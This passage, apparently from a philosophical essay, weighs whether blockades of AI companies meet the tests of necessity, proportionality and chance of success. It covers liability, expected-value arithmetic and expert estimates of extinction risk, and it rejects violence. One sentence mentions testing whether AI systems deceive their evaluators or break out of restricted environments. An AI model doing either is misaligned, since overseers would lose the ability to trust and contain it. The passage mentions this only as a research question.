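Activists might reply that disruption can win smaller things quickly, or that a group that has already organised will be ready when a shocking event changes public opinion. A route that took only one year would be in time 25% of the time, even if the median time left were six months. But there is no sign yet that blockades of AI companies work that fast. Short deadlines may also tempt people who have given up on persuasion to physically stop the work, for example by sabotaging computing equipment. This is one reason activists need to settle their limits before they feel rushed.

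It also matters whether the protesters themselves caused the shortage of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who destroys his Taser and then has only a gun for self-defence. He seems unlikely to satisfy the necessity test when he shoots, and leaving the Taser at home when he expected an attack seems little better. A movement that neglected mass lawful organising for three years could face a similar objection if it now says it is too late to start.

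That charge is unfair to someone who joined last month, and AI companies have themselves used up much of the time by moving so fast. The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Jonas Haeg's view that a person defending himself against a culpable attacker may be judged only on the options he has now. But it is far from obvious that everyone at an AI company is culpable, so the activists would have to argue for that before relying on Haeg's view.

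Finally, haste makes mistakes more likely. In the discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action*, one commenter imagines many people wondering whether to blockade OpenAI. Most decide it would do harm, perhaps by making its engineers hostile to safety work or spreading a misleading picture of the problem. A small minority disagrees and goes ahead. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. When anyone in a group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. If a blockade is a bad idea and each of ten people independently has a 10% chance of thinking it a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 65%. The commenter advises consulting more people and thinking for longer.

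The activists' best answer is that delay can be a mistake too, and that a brief blockade is easier to recover from than extinction. But a movement may not easily recover its reputation, and the deadline example suggests that little is lost by consulting first. With a two-year median, three months of consultation reduces the chance that the blockade takes effect in time by about 8%. With a six-month median, the reduction is 29%, but a blockade that needs three years to take effect would almost certainly come too late anyway.

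## Proportionality: what a disruption costs and who pays

A short deadline may excuse activists from trying one more petition, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the people a blockade delays. To judge whether a blockade is proportionate, we need to know how much harm it does (C(a) in the earlier notation) and who bears it. Someone who helps create a danger has less right to complain about being harmed by efforts to stop it than someone who had no part in it.

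### What a blockade can cost

| Cost | Who bears it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Staff, visitors, neighbours, drivers | Number of people delayed, multiplied by the length of the delay |
| Lost income | Hourly workers, nearby shops, the company | Wages and sales lost, minus whatever people make up later |
| Delayed emergency services | Patients and people in danger | Vehicles held up, and the added risk to life from each delay |
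| Fear | Staff and their families | Surveys, absences, spending on security |
| Police and court time | Taxpayers, jurors, other people who need the police | Hours worked by officers, lawyers, judges and jurors |
| Delay to useful AI work | People the work would have helped | Length of the delay, multiplied by the value of the work |
| Weaker respect for law | Everyone | Later offences that imitate the protest, surveys of attitudes |

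Lost public support is a cost too, though it falls mainly on the movement itself.

Lost time is the easiest of these to count. Suppose a sit-in keeps 150 people out of an office for ten minutes each, a total of 25 hours, and a road blockade holds up 3,000 people for 40 minutes each, a total of 2,000 hours. Suppose the blockade also delays four ambulances, and each patient's chance of dying rises by one percentage point. If each patient would otherwise have lived another 20 years, the expected loss is about 7,000 hours of life. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small risk to a few patients can outweigh the delay to everyone else. The comparison also equates an hour in traffic with an hour of lost life, which exaggerates the harm done by the traffic.

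Adding up the hours people lose hides differences in how much the disruption harms each of them. A salaried engineer who gets to her desk late loses almost nothing, while a cleaner or a courier may lose part of a day's pay. The people with the least influence over AI may therefore lose the most income.

Court time can easily exceed the time lost at the blocked door. At six hours a day, the ten-day trial that Wynd Kaufmyn expected would have taken 720 hours from twelve jurors alone. Activists can object that prosecutors choose whether to hold a trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ronald Dworkin's view that governments have a special responsibility to protect civil disobedients when this would not greatly damage other policies, which may mean not prosecuting them. But organisers who expect arrests can foresee the court time, so it should count in the proportionality test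 even if prosecutors share responsibility for it.

A blockade that slows an AI company down may delay research that would have led to a new medicine, or the work of the company's own safety researchers. Activists cannot count the delay to dangerous work as a benefit and ignore the delay to useful work. Critics who say that a padlock on a Saturday is too trivial to slow dangerous research cannot also object that it holds up a cure.

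Weaker respect for law is the hardest harm to measure. Critics quoted in the encyclopedia fear that disobedience teaches people that anyone may break the law when they feel the urge. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt adds that officials can quietly overlook many minor offences, but that law-abiding people may feel distressed and insecure if officials ignore one committed openly in front of them. The encyclopedia says, however, that civil disobedience may not encourage others to break the law. Counting imitators would help, but it is hard to tell who they are. For example, the students who occupied OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 may have copied Stop AI or had the idea themselves.

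### Legal protests can do more harm than illegal ones

A lawful protest can do more harm than an unlawful one. Joseph Raz gives the example of a lawful strike by ambulance workers, who use no force, but a patient may die waiting for them. Spraying a slogan on a wall is a crime, but the result is a cleaning bill.

A march with a permit could delay more ambulances than an illegal sit-in at an office door. Legality still affects the total harm, because breaking the law takes up police and court time and may weaken respect for law. Organisers of a permitted march also tell the authorities their route, so ambulance crews can avoid it.

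Brownlee thinks lawbreakers should take similar care. She regards it as a mark of civility to warn emergency services that a protest will get in their way, though she does not require lawbreakers to warn the police, who would probably stop the protest before it began. The political theorist Andrew Sabl, whom the encyclopedia also cites, describes civil disobedience as a way to raise costs for opponents without undermining the state's basic functions. Blocking an ambulance route would undermine emergency care, which is one of those functions.

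### Who has lost the right not to be burdened

A person is liable to a harm if she has lost, through her own conduct, the right not to suffer it. In *Proportionate Defense*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan uses this idea to distinguish two forms of proportionality. Narrow proportionality limits what one may do to people who are liable. If the only way to stop someone from viciously pinching you is to kill him, you have to put up with the pinch, because pinching you does not make him liable to be killed. Wide proportionality limits what one may do to people who are not liable at all. Harming them is usually permissible only as a lesser evil, when it is necessary to spare other innocent people a substantially greater harm.

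One act can fail both tests. In 1984 Bernard Goetz shot four panhandlers in a New York subway car. McMahan thinks the harm to them was far more than any threat they posed could justify, and that the shooting also exposed the other passengers, who were trapped in the car, to excessive risk.

The narrow test is more permissive and can allow a defender to kill a torturer, even if death is a greater harm than the torture. The wide test almost never allows a defender to do a bystander more harm than the defense prevents. By the same reasoning, Lai thinks protests that impose costs indiscriminately are more likely to be disproportionate.

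McMahan says that a person who is only partly responsible for a danger may be liable to some harm, and that any harm beyond that needs a lesser-evil justification. Suppose an employee is liable to a ten-minute delay, but a blockade delays her for an hour. The activists then have to justify the other fifty minutes much as they would justify delaying a bystander.

The number of people harmed also matters. British forces killed about 650 Argentine soldiers to keep the Falkland Islands, which had 1,800 inhabitants. McMahan suggests that if victory had required killing another 100,000, none of the soldiers would have been liable to be killed. So even if each employee of an AI company is liable to a short delay for a worthwhile aim, delaying thousands of them to achieve something trivial could still be excessive.

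The closest model for judging the burden on ordinary employees is McMahan's account of economic sanctions. In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), McMahan argues that most Russian civilians bear very little responsibility for their country's invasion of Ukraine. Even so, he argues, once the invasion had made some harm unavoidable, it was fairer for them to suffer minor hardships than for Ukrainians, who had no responsibility, to be killed. But he thinks sanctions are permissible only if they are likely enough to work, and he regrets that they burden Russians who bravely opposed the war. A blockade has the same drawback, since it may delay employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* or are trying to make AI safer.

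### Executives, employees, neighbours and drivers

Executives are the people most plausibly liable, because they decide what their companies build. If they are recklessly endangering everyone, they can hardly complain about a demonstration, bad publicity or some lost profit. But a blocked entrance may barely affect them, because they can work elsewhere. It is more likely to delay receptionists and junior staff.

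People disagree about whether those employees are liable even to inconvenience. Activists can say that employees choose to work for the company, often have other options, and contribute more directly to the danger than a Russian civilian does to a war. If someone must bear a small burden to reduce that danger, it seems fair that the employees should. Their defenders can reply that liability requires an unjustified threat, and that the two sides disagree about whether there is one. Many employees reasonably believe that their work will do more good than harm, and some took the job to make AI safer. Cleaners and payroll staff contribute very little to the danger even if it is real. The activists' argument is fairly strong for a researcher who shares their fears and builds more powerful systems anyway, but weak for a cleaner, and a padlocked door inconveniences both.

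Activists can avoid relying on this argument by choosing a protest that would be proportionate even if no employee were liable. A ten-minute delay might pass that test if the protest had a reasonable chance of achieving something. Shutting an office for a month would be much harder to defend without showing that its employees had lost some of their rights.

Neighbouring tenants are not liable, because renting space near an AI company does not make anyone responsible for what it builds. Passing drivers are not liable either, so any harm to either group has to pass the wide test. Drivers have a further complaint when activists block a road to get the government's attention, because the activists are using the drivers' delay as their means, whereas a neighbour who cannot use a shared entrance suffers a side effect of the protest. McMahan notes that most people think it worse to harm someone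 as a means than as a side effect.

Almost everyone would be liable to some harm if drivers were liable to disruption because many of them use AI products and so help fund the danger. McMahan is disturbed that his ideas about slight responsibility could make it easier to justify harming civilians in war, and activists should be at least as wary of extending those ideas to anyone with a chatbot subscription.

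### Choosing the target and the method

Parsimony, the rule against using more disruption than the aim requires, applies to where activists protest as well as to what they do there.

Blocking a company's door usually does less unnecessary harm than blocking a public road. It delays fewer people, is less likely to hold up an ambulance, and puts more of the burden on people who have some connection to the company. It also makes the protest's target obvious. McMahan asks whether it is worse to impose an undeserved burden on someone wholly innocent than on someone who was already liable to a smaller burden. He is unsure, but many people's intuitions about punishment suggest that it is. If so, that is another reason to prefer blocking the door.

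A road blockade can attract more attention, and its organisers may argue that only governments can enact a ban and that governments notice disrupted traffic. To satisfy parsimony, they would have to show that the extra attention is worth the extra harm and that they could not get it with less harm, for instance through a sit-in at a government building.

A protest's method matters even when its location stays the same. If the OpenAI blockaders had accepted the police offer to move to the pavement, they could have displayed the same signs and spoken to the same staff without keeping anyone out. They therefore have to justify the chain separately from the protest itself.

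Even if the blockaders were right not to stay on the pavement, they could probably have made their point without a padlocked chain. Their best argument is that people ignore protests on pavements, and that a chain and some arrests make news. But sitting in front of a door, as Stop AI did at Anthropic in November 2026, can also lead to arrests. It is also safer in a fire, because the protesters can stand up and nobody has to unlock or cut a chain.

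Brownlee thinks ordinary mischief may be more parsimonious than breaking an injunction, other things being equal, because breaking an injunction can look like a challenge to the court's authority. This counts against returning to OpenAI's door after a judge has ordered a protester to stay away, as Guido Reichstadter allegedly did.

Brownlee adds that parsimony restricts influential people more than outsiders, because their influence gives them easier ways to be effective. A senior researcher who can get a meeting with the company's board or a senator has less excuse for blocking a door than a retired teacher does.

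### Why attacks on people are excluded

Prosecutors charged the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home in April 2026 with attempting to kill Altman and a security guard. According to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026), the firebomb set a gate on fire, and nobody was hurt. The man then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. These were still allegations on 8 July, when a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

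We can reject an attack like this without estimating the risk from AI, because it violates its targets' rights. Nobody could plausibly claim that a guard, or whoever happens to be inside an office, has lost the right not to be burned.

Killing an AI company's executive would leave the company, its staff and its computers in place, so it would not remove the danger that is supposed to make him liable. This differs from one of McMahan's examples, in which a careful driver's car malfunctions and is about to kill a man having a picnic. A soldier can save the man only by blowing up the car. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to be killed, although she is hardly responsible, but in her case the killing stops the car. Even in war, McMahan thinks slightly responsible civilians are normally not liable to be killed, though he leaves open an extreme hypothetical case in which killing 500 of them would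 end the war.

An attacker who argues that preventing extinction is important enough to override anyone's rights is making a lesser-evil justification, which requires the attack to be necessary. Activists can still lobby, march, strike and sit in front of doors, and there is no good reason to think that violence would work better. Raising the estimated risk of extinction does not help the attacker, because it strengthens the case for every method that might reduce the risk, including the nonviolent ones.

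Lai defends some political violence, including self-defence against police brutality and some rioting against racist policing. But his necessity requirement applies to violence too, so his view does not support unnecessary attacks.

Threats fail for the same reasons, even if nobody carries them out. They work by making people afraid of an attack that would be wrong, and the fear spreads well beyond the person threatened. Henrys reports in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home* that Altman published a photograph of his partner and child after the firebombing, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. His child is not liable to any harm, even if Altman is liable to some because of his decisions at OpenAI.

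## Proportionality: weighing disruption against an uncertain catastrophe

A blockade at best makes human extinction slightly less likely. Its benefit is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss, and this is what should be weighed against the delay it causes. An activist who skips this weighing because a few hundred late arrivals are trivial beside eight billion deaths is treating the blockade as if it would prevent those deaths.

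This is the earlier condition for proportionality, with avoiding the catastrophe as the aim. Let D be the amount by which an act lowers the probability of catastrophe, and let G be the size of the loss. The act is proportionate if

D × G > C(a)

D is negative if the act makes the catastrophe more likely.

### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth

Suppose a blockade delays 500 people by two hours each, a total of 1,000 person-hours, and lowers the risk of human extinction by one in ten billion. With eight billion people alive, that reduction saves 0.8 lives in expectation. If each life saved lasts another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours, the expected gain is about 280,000 person-hours.

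| Effect on extinction risk | Expected lives | Gain or loss in person-hours | Balance after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by one in ten billion | 0.8 saved | 280,000 gained | +279,000 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Rises by one in ten billion | 0.8 lost | 280,000 lost | −281,000 |

All these figures except the world's population are invented, but the blockade passes the proportionality test so easily that changing them would make little difference. Its expected benefit would equal its harm even if it lowered the risk by only one in 2.8 trillion.

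But almost any other action would pass this test too. Reducing the risk by one in ten billion would also outweigh delaying 140,000 people for two hours, perhaps by closing a city's main bridges for a morning. Activists who thought they could lower the risk by one in a million could claim to save 8,000 lives in expectation, and by this arithmetic alone they could justify burning down an occupied office.

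Some philosophers would also count everyone who might be born if humanity survives, which makes G far larger. Counting them increases both the benefit of helpful blockades and the harm of harmful ones, so it does not help anyone tell them apart.

### Everything depends on the sign

A blockade could raise the risk by turning engineers against safety work or keeping people from doing it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Activists who kept him from his desk for two hours might make extinction slightly more likely if he is right about his work, or slightly less likely if he is wrong.

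Let q be the activists' probability that their blockade lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and suppose that otherwise it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected gain in person-hours is then

(2q − 1) × 280,000

The expected gain exceeds the 1,000 hours of delay if q is above about 50.2%. It is about 5,600 hours if q is 51%, but if q is 49%, the blockade has an expected loss of about 5,600 hours on top of the delay. So whether the blockade is proportionate depends on whether the activists are slightly more or slightly less than half sure that they are helping.

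If the risk of extinction is 10%, lowering it by one in ten billion brings it to 9.99999999%. No survey or experiment could detect an effect this small, and nobody can observe how the century would have gone without the disruption. Research on whether disruption wins public support is relevant, but it doesn't show how much a shift in opinion would change the risk of extinction.

If activists have no idea whether the blockade would help or harm, they may set q at 50%. The possible gains and losses then cancel out, and the blockade fails the proportionality test because it causes the loss of 1,000 hours for no expected benefit.

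Lawful campaigners face the same uncertainty, since a petition might irritate the officials who receive it. But a petition doesn't take up hours of strangers' time, so its organisers don't owe strangers the same justification.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In a story by Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But the mugger can keep increasing the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

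An obvious way to protect Pascal from his mugger is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. If the threshold is one in a million, our blockade's effect on the risk of extinction counts as zero, and the blockade fails the proportionality test.

Activists often reply that a 10% chance of catastrophe is nothing like the mugger's promise. They are right that the danger is much more likely, and a government deciding whether to ban superintelligence could not dismiss it as too unlikely to matter. But the small probability in this example is the chance that the blockade prevents the catastrophe, and that stays small even if the danger is large.

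Ignoring any change in risk below a threshold of one in a million causes worse problems. A single voter has very little chance of deciding a national election, yet few people think she should ignore that chance when deciding whether to vote. A threshold also gives different answers depending on whether actions are assessed separately or together. Ten thousand blockades that each lower the risk by one in ten billion would together lower it by one in a million, so the campaign would meet the threshold even though each blockade alone would not. An AI company could likewise keep a dangerous project below the threshold by dividing it into steps that each add less than one in a million to the risk.

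Brownlee discusses a similar difficulty with climate change. One person driving an SUV does no noticeable harm, but millions of drivers together do, and she argues that it can be necessary to restrain such behaviour before it adds up to a catastrophe. If she is right, we cannot ignore small contributions just because they are small.

Unlike the blockader, the voter also knows which side her action helps. A tiny effect in a known direction can be worth a small burden. So the better objection to the blockade is that nobody knows whether it will help or backfire, and a threshold deals with that problem only by accident.

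### Requiring evidence that others could accept

A more promising rule would let activists count a benefit only if they can support it with evidence that reasonable people outside their movement could accept. It resembles the Californian jury instruction, under which jurors consider what a reasonable person would have believed. Activists would need such evidence both that AI could cause a catastrophe and that the blockade makes one less likely.

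Much of the evidence for the first claim is expert opinion. The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts asked researchers the question again in December 2024 but did not publish the answers until September 2026.

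Two smaller surveys are more recent. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 AI researchers, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes one by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet of 50 Nordic researchers and experts.

Several people who have worked on advanced AI have also estimated the chance of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, gave a figure in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton endorsed a similar figure that month. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes estimates by Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams.

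| Who | When | What might happen | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | The same | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century | More than four in ten said at least 10% |
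| 50 Nordic researchers and experts (Svenska Dagbladet) | November 2026 | Extinction or a comparable, permanent loss of human control | Before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some thought no estimate was possible |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
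| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | Extinction | None stated | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Many of these figures are near 10%, but they are not all estimates of the same thing. The AI Impacts question includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, left out those outcomes when he described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", as quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The person-hours example counts only deaths, so the survey's 10% should not be used as the chance of losing eight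 billion lives.

Other estimates are vaguer still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Such a catastrophe could mean extinction or something much less bad. The paper also cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic".

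Wording also affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two ways of asking when machines could do people's work produced median dates more than 69 years apart.

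Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent invitations for its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses and got a response rate of about 10%. Portfolio notes that the sample probably contains too few researchers from leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Results can be much more distorted when the respondents have chosen to attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the 2023 question for an audience at Harvard University, whose median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The interviews with Irving and Nanda come from a series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

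Hinton himself said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Sceptics raise stronger objections. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could easily produce a virus to wipe out humanity, because every step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks centralised control of AI is a bigger danger than an AI takeover.

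Khlaaf's standard is too strict for deciding what precautions to take, because the only complete test of whether AI will kill everyone is to wait and see. People can still test parts of the argument, such as whether AI systems deceive their evaluators or break out of restricted environments. If activists need falsifiable claims, companies that say their future systems will be safe need them too.

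The estimates are not measurements, but there is enough expert concern that a reasonable outsider should take the first claim seriously. Even so, they are no evidence for the second. Let r be the risk of catastrophe and f the fraction of it that a blockade removes. Then

D = r × f

Raising r from 1% to 50% makes D only fifty times larger, whereas f could be one in a thousand, one in a trillion or negative. Arguments about whether the risk is 5% or 50% therefore concern the less uncertain part of the calculation.

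Conditional estimates are more useful. Williams's 70% applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he also gave a figure for a world with regulation, the difference would show how much he thought regulation could reduce the risk. Hubinger's estimate also appears to be conditional. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, describes it as the chance without proper safeguards and adds that Hubinger considers current risks low. Even with a good estimate of what regulation would achieve, we would still need to know whether blocking a door makes regulation more likely.

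This rule therefore stops activists from justifying any blockade they want by citing a small risk of extinction. They have to show that the blockade helps, or justify it by a nearer aim whose value and chances of success outsiders can judge. A new movement with no record to point to can start with small disruptions, which need less evidence because they do less harm, so the rule is less unfair to new movements than it may seem.

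### Capping what activists may do to people who are not liable

Activists could also accept a fixed limit on what they do to people who are not liable, whatever the expected benefits. The limit might allow them to delay a stranger by an hour but never to injure her or hold up her ambulance. This would reliably rule out burning down the office, because no estimate of D could raise the limit.

Activists also need a limit on the total harm, because a limit on the harm to each person would still let them delay a million people by an hour each, or a million hours in total. Any particular number will be somewhat arbitrary. Some philosophers would add that a strict limit becomes implausible in extreme cases. If delaying a stranger by three hours really would save humanity, it would be absurd to stop after one. Real blockaders, however, don't know that their delays will work, as the activists in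 this example do.

Brownlee thinks it is better to justify a protest as a lesser injustice committed to avoid a greater one. She is wary of just choosing the less harmful act, because that is too simple for cases involving people's lives, needs and rights. On her view, a roadblock may be harmful but still far less evil than an unjust war or the devastation of old-growth forests.

This gives rights more weight but, like the second half of her parsimony condition, it compares the act with the threat rather than with the good the act is likely to do. A roadblock that fails to save the forest does a small injustice to the drivers without preventing the larger one to the forest.

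A cap therefore prevents the worst abuses of the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a milder protest does more good than harm. A protest that causes only a ten-minute delay is within any sensible cap, but it is still a bad idea if it makes a catastrophe more likely.

### Could every group have the same permission?

Some people fear a catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or falling birth rates. If a small chance of preventing a vast harm justifies a blockade by AI activists, it also justifies one by each of these groups.

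It is not clear that society would grind to a halt if many groups protested this way. If 200 groups each held one of our 1,000-person-hour blockades every week, they would use up about 10.4 million person-hours a year, equivalent to roughly 30 lives of 40 years each. If even one of the groups lowered the risk of extinction by one in 200 million, it would save about 40 expected lives, more than the equivalent of 30 lost to all the blockades.

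The main difficulty is that groups can fear opposite things. Some people believe that slowing AI would condemn millions to die of diseases it could have cured. By the activists' reasoning, they could block the doors of PauseAI, or of a legislature about to vote for a ban. Each side could show that its own blockade passed the proportionality test and that the other's was a disaster. People at AI companies can reason this way too. Someone who thinks her laboratory is the most careful one may conclude that anything that speeds it up makes humanity safer.

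Brownlee replies to a related worry, that accepting a necessity defence for climate activists would encourage spurious ones. She says the problem is no more pressing for climate activism than for other cases where people may plead necessity, and that it is disrespectful to hold activists accountable for what other people independently decide to do. This is a fair answer to the charge that AI activists would be to blame for later, less justified blockades, but it does not settle which rule everyone should be given.

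She also suggests that courts worried about a flood of such cases could ask whether activists had coordinated with other groups, as Rawls requires. Coordination might help groups that fear nuclear war and groups that fear pandemics take turns protesting, but it would not help two groups that each see the other's success as the catastrophe.

A rule that everyone could use would therefore have to require evidence. It could allow disruption by groups that can show outsiders both a serious danger and a good reason to think their protest reduces it. AI activists would come closer than many groups to showing a serious danger, but they would have as much trouble as anyone justifying the belief that their protest reduces it.

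### Counting the benefits lost to delay

If AI would bring great benefits, slowing it down would delay them. Alliancy reports that nearly half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey expected AI to benefit humanity overall, even though more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe this century. Nearly 40% wanted to slow down the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension.

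Under Hurka's rule, a war's incidental benefits cannot help to justify it, but it would be odd to exclude incidental losses too. Citizens can surely object to a war because it will cause a recession. This asymmetry puts activists at a disadvantage. If they are trying to prevent extinction, they cannot count an unrelated benefit of their blockade, but they do have to count any delay it causes to new medicines. Activists with wider aims can count more kinds of benefit. Stop AI, which now also campaigns about lost jobs, could count jobs that its protests helped to save, provided that saving them was a just aim.

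The harm a pause would do depends on what one expects from AI. Suppose advanced AI would prevent six million deaths a year, about a tenth of the world's total. A one-year pause would then lead to six million more deaths, equal to 0.075% of the world's eight billion people. So the pause would be worthwhile, counting only the lives of people alive now, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

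If the risk is 10%, the pause needs to remove less than a hundredth of it to prevent more deaths than it causes. If the risk is 0.05%, the pause causes more deaths than it prevents even if it removes the risk completely. The expert estimates therefore matter a great deal when deciding whether to pause, much more than when judging a blockade.

A permanent ban is harder to defend on these figures, because another six million people would die every year without the benefits of AI. If the ban removed a 10% risk of extinction, it would save 800 million expected lives, and deaths from the lost benefits would reach that number after about 133 years. If it removed a 1% risk, those deaths would equal the expected lives saved after about 13 years. Counting future generations complicates the comparison, because extinction would deprive them of life and a ban would deprive them of the benefits. But to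 justify its demand, Stop AI needs a much higher estimate of the risk, or a much lower estimate of the benefits, than PauseAI does.

Critics can misuse this reasoning as easily as activists can, by multiplying a made-up delay by a vast benefit. If our two-hour blockade delayed all of AI's benefits by two hours, about 1,400 more people would die. To make up for that, the blockade would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one in six million, far more than the one in ten billion in the example. But keeping people out of one office for two hours is very unlikely to delay every future cure by two hours.

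### How people have weighed climate disobedience

Climate activists also disrupt other people's lives to prevent a catastrophe, but they have much better evidence for the harm. In the comments on *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action (including civil disobedience)*, one person points out that experts widely agree that adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere is bad but do not agree that AI will cause extinction. The poster replies that people don't have to believe AI will cause extinction to support a moratorium, and cites a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 32.5%. AI risk researchers are a much narrower group than climate scientists, since people who think the danger is negligible rarely join the field.

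The commenter also notes that even badly designed climate policies often reduce emissions somewhat, whereas a badly designed AI policy might not reduce the danger at all. The author rightly answers that this is an argument for good policies, but the difference still makes climate protest easier to justify, because climate protest can do some good even if politicians respond clumsily.

Some climate protests have the further advantage that the direction of their effect is fairly clear. When Kenneth Ward closed a pipeline valve, he kept some oil from flowing for a while, and it is reasonable to think that burning less oil causes less warming, though the effect was tiny. AI danger has no agreed unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, so if protesters lock an engineer out for an afternoon, nobody can say how much danger the engineer's work would have produced.

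Other climate protests are closer to the AI blockades. Brownlee considers a well-conducted roadblock parsimonious when set against the devastation of old-growth forests. She accepts that lost revenue is relevant but wants it put in context. Rosa Parks's refusal to move delayed a bus and may have lost the company some passengers that day, and hardly anyone thinks that made her protest disproportionate. But Parks was resisting an injustice on the bus itself, so her protest was directly connected to the wrong.

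British courts have treated climate activists inconsistently. According to Brownlee, a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists in 2008 after they occupied Kingsnorth power station and did £30,000 of damage. A later jury convicted 20 people who had planned to occupy and vandalise the power station at Ratcliffe. In 2011 the judge gave 18 of them sentences ranging from a conditional discharge to 90 hours of unpaid work. He praised their motives, citing their "genuine concern for others", and did not need to decide how much warming they would have prevented.

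Strong evidence of the harm from climate change has not settled whether disruptive climate protest helps. In October 2022 two activists threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in London. Mégret and Khoday (2023), in *“We Want to Live!” Climate Change and the Limits of Civil Disobedience*, note that protests of this kind drew condemnation even from people who clearly wanted stronger action on global warming. They also argue that civil disobedience has succeeded less often than people usually think, partly because wider social changes may have produced the results credited to it, and they ask whether climate disobedience might be both necessary and counterproductive. AI activists would face the same question even if every expert agreed with them about the danger.

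## Chance of success: what must be likely, and how likely

Activists who cannot show that a blockade makes extinction less likely may still be able to show that it will achieve something smaller, such as a news report or a company's promise to publish its safety tests. Whether that is enough to pass the test depends on why the test requires a chance of success.

### Why war needs a prospect of success

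If a war cannot achieve its aims, its destruction is "to no purpose", as *Proportionality and Necessity* puts it. According to McInerney, in *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, success means achieving the just cause. The condition sets no numerical threshold for a "reasonable" chance of success, but Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, takes "reasonable" to mean "not very low".

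Lang considers an obvious objection. If a country may not fight when it is almost bound to lose, then the stronger an aggressor is, the less right its victims have to resist, which seems to favour the aggressor. He replies that governments order soldiers to fight and should not waste their lives on a defence that will gain nothing for anyone. He adds that civilians will die too, possibly in greater numbers if the odds are impossible.

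Success can also mean less than victory. Public Discourse (2023) argued that Ukraine had already succeeded against Russia by surviving, and called both "reasonable hope" and "success" murky. Survival is a sensible measure for a country that was fighting to survive. But a group that chooses its measure afterwards can always claim success. Activists who block a door to stop AI development could see that nothing has changed and still say the protest succeeded because a television crew came. They should therefore say what they want to achieve before they act.

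### The victim who cannot win

The success condition allows defensive harm only if it has a reasonable chance of success, so victims who expect to lose would have to submit. *Honorable Survivors* (2022) describes a case from the philosopher Helen Frowe in which a woman cannot stop a man from raping her but breaks his wrist while resisting. Almost everyone thinks she may do this, yet under the success condition she seems to have wronged him.

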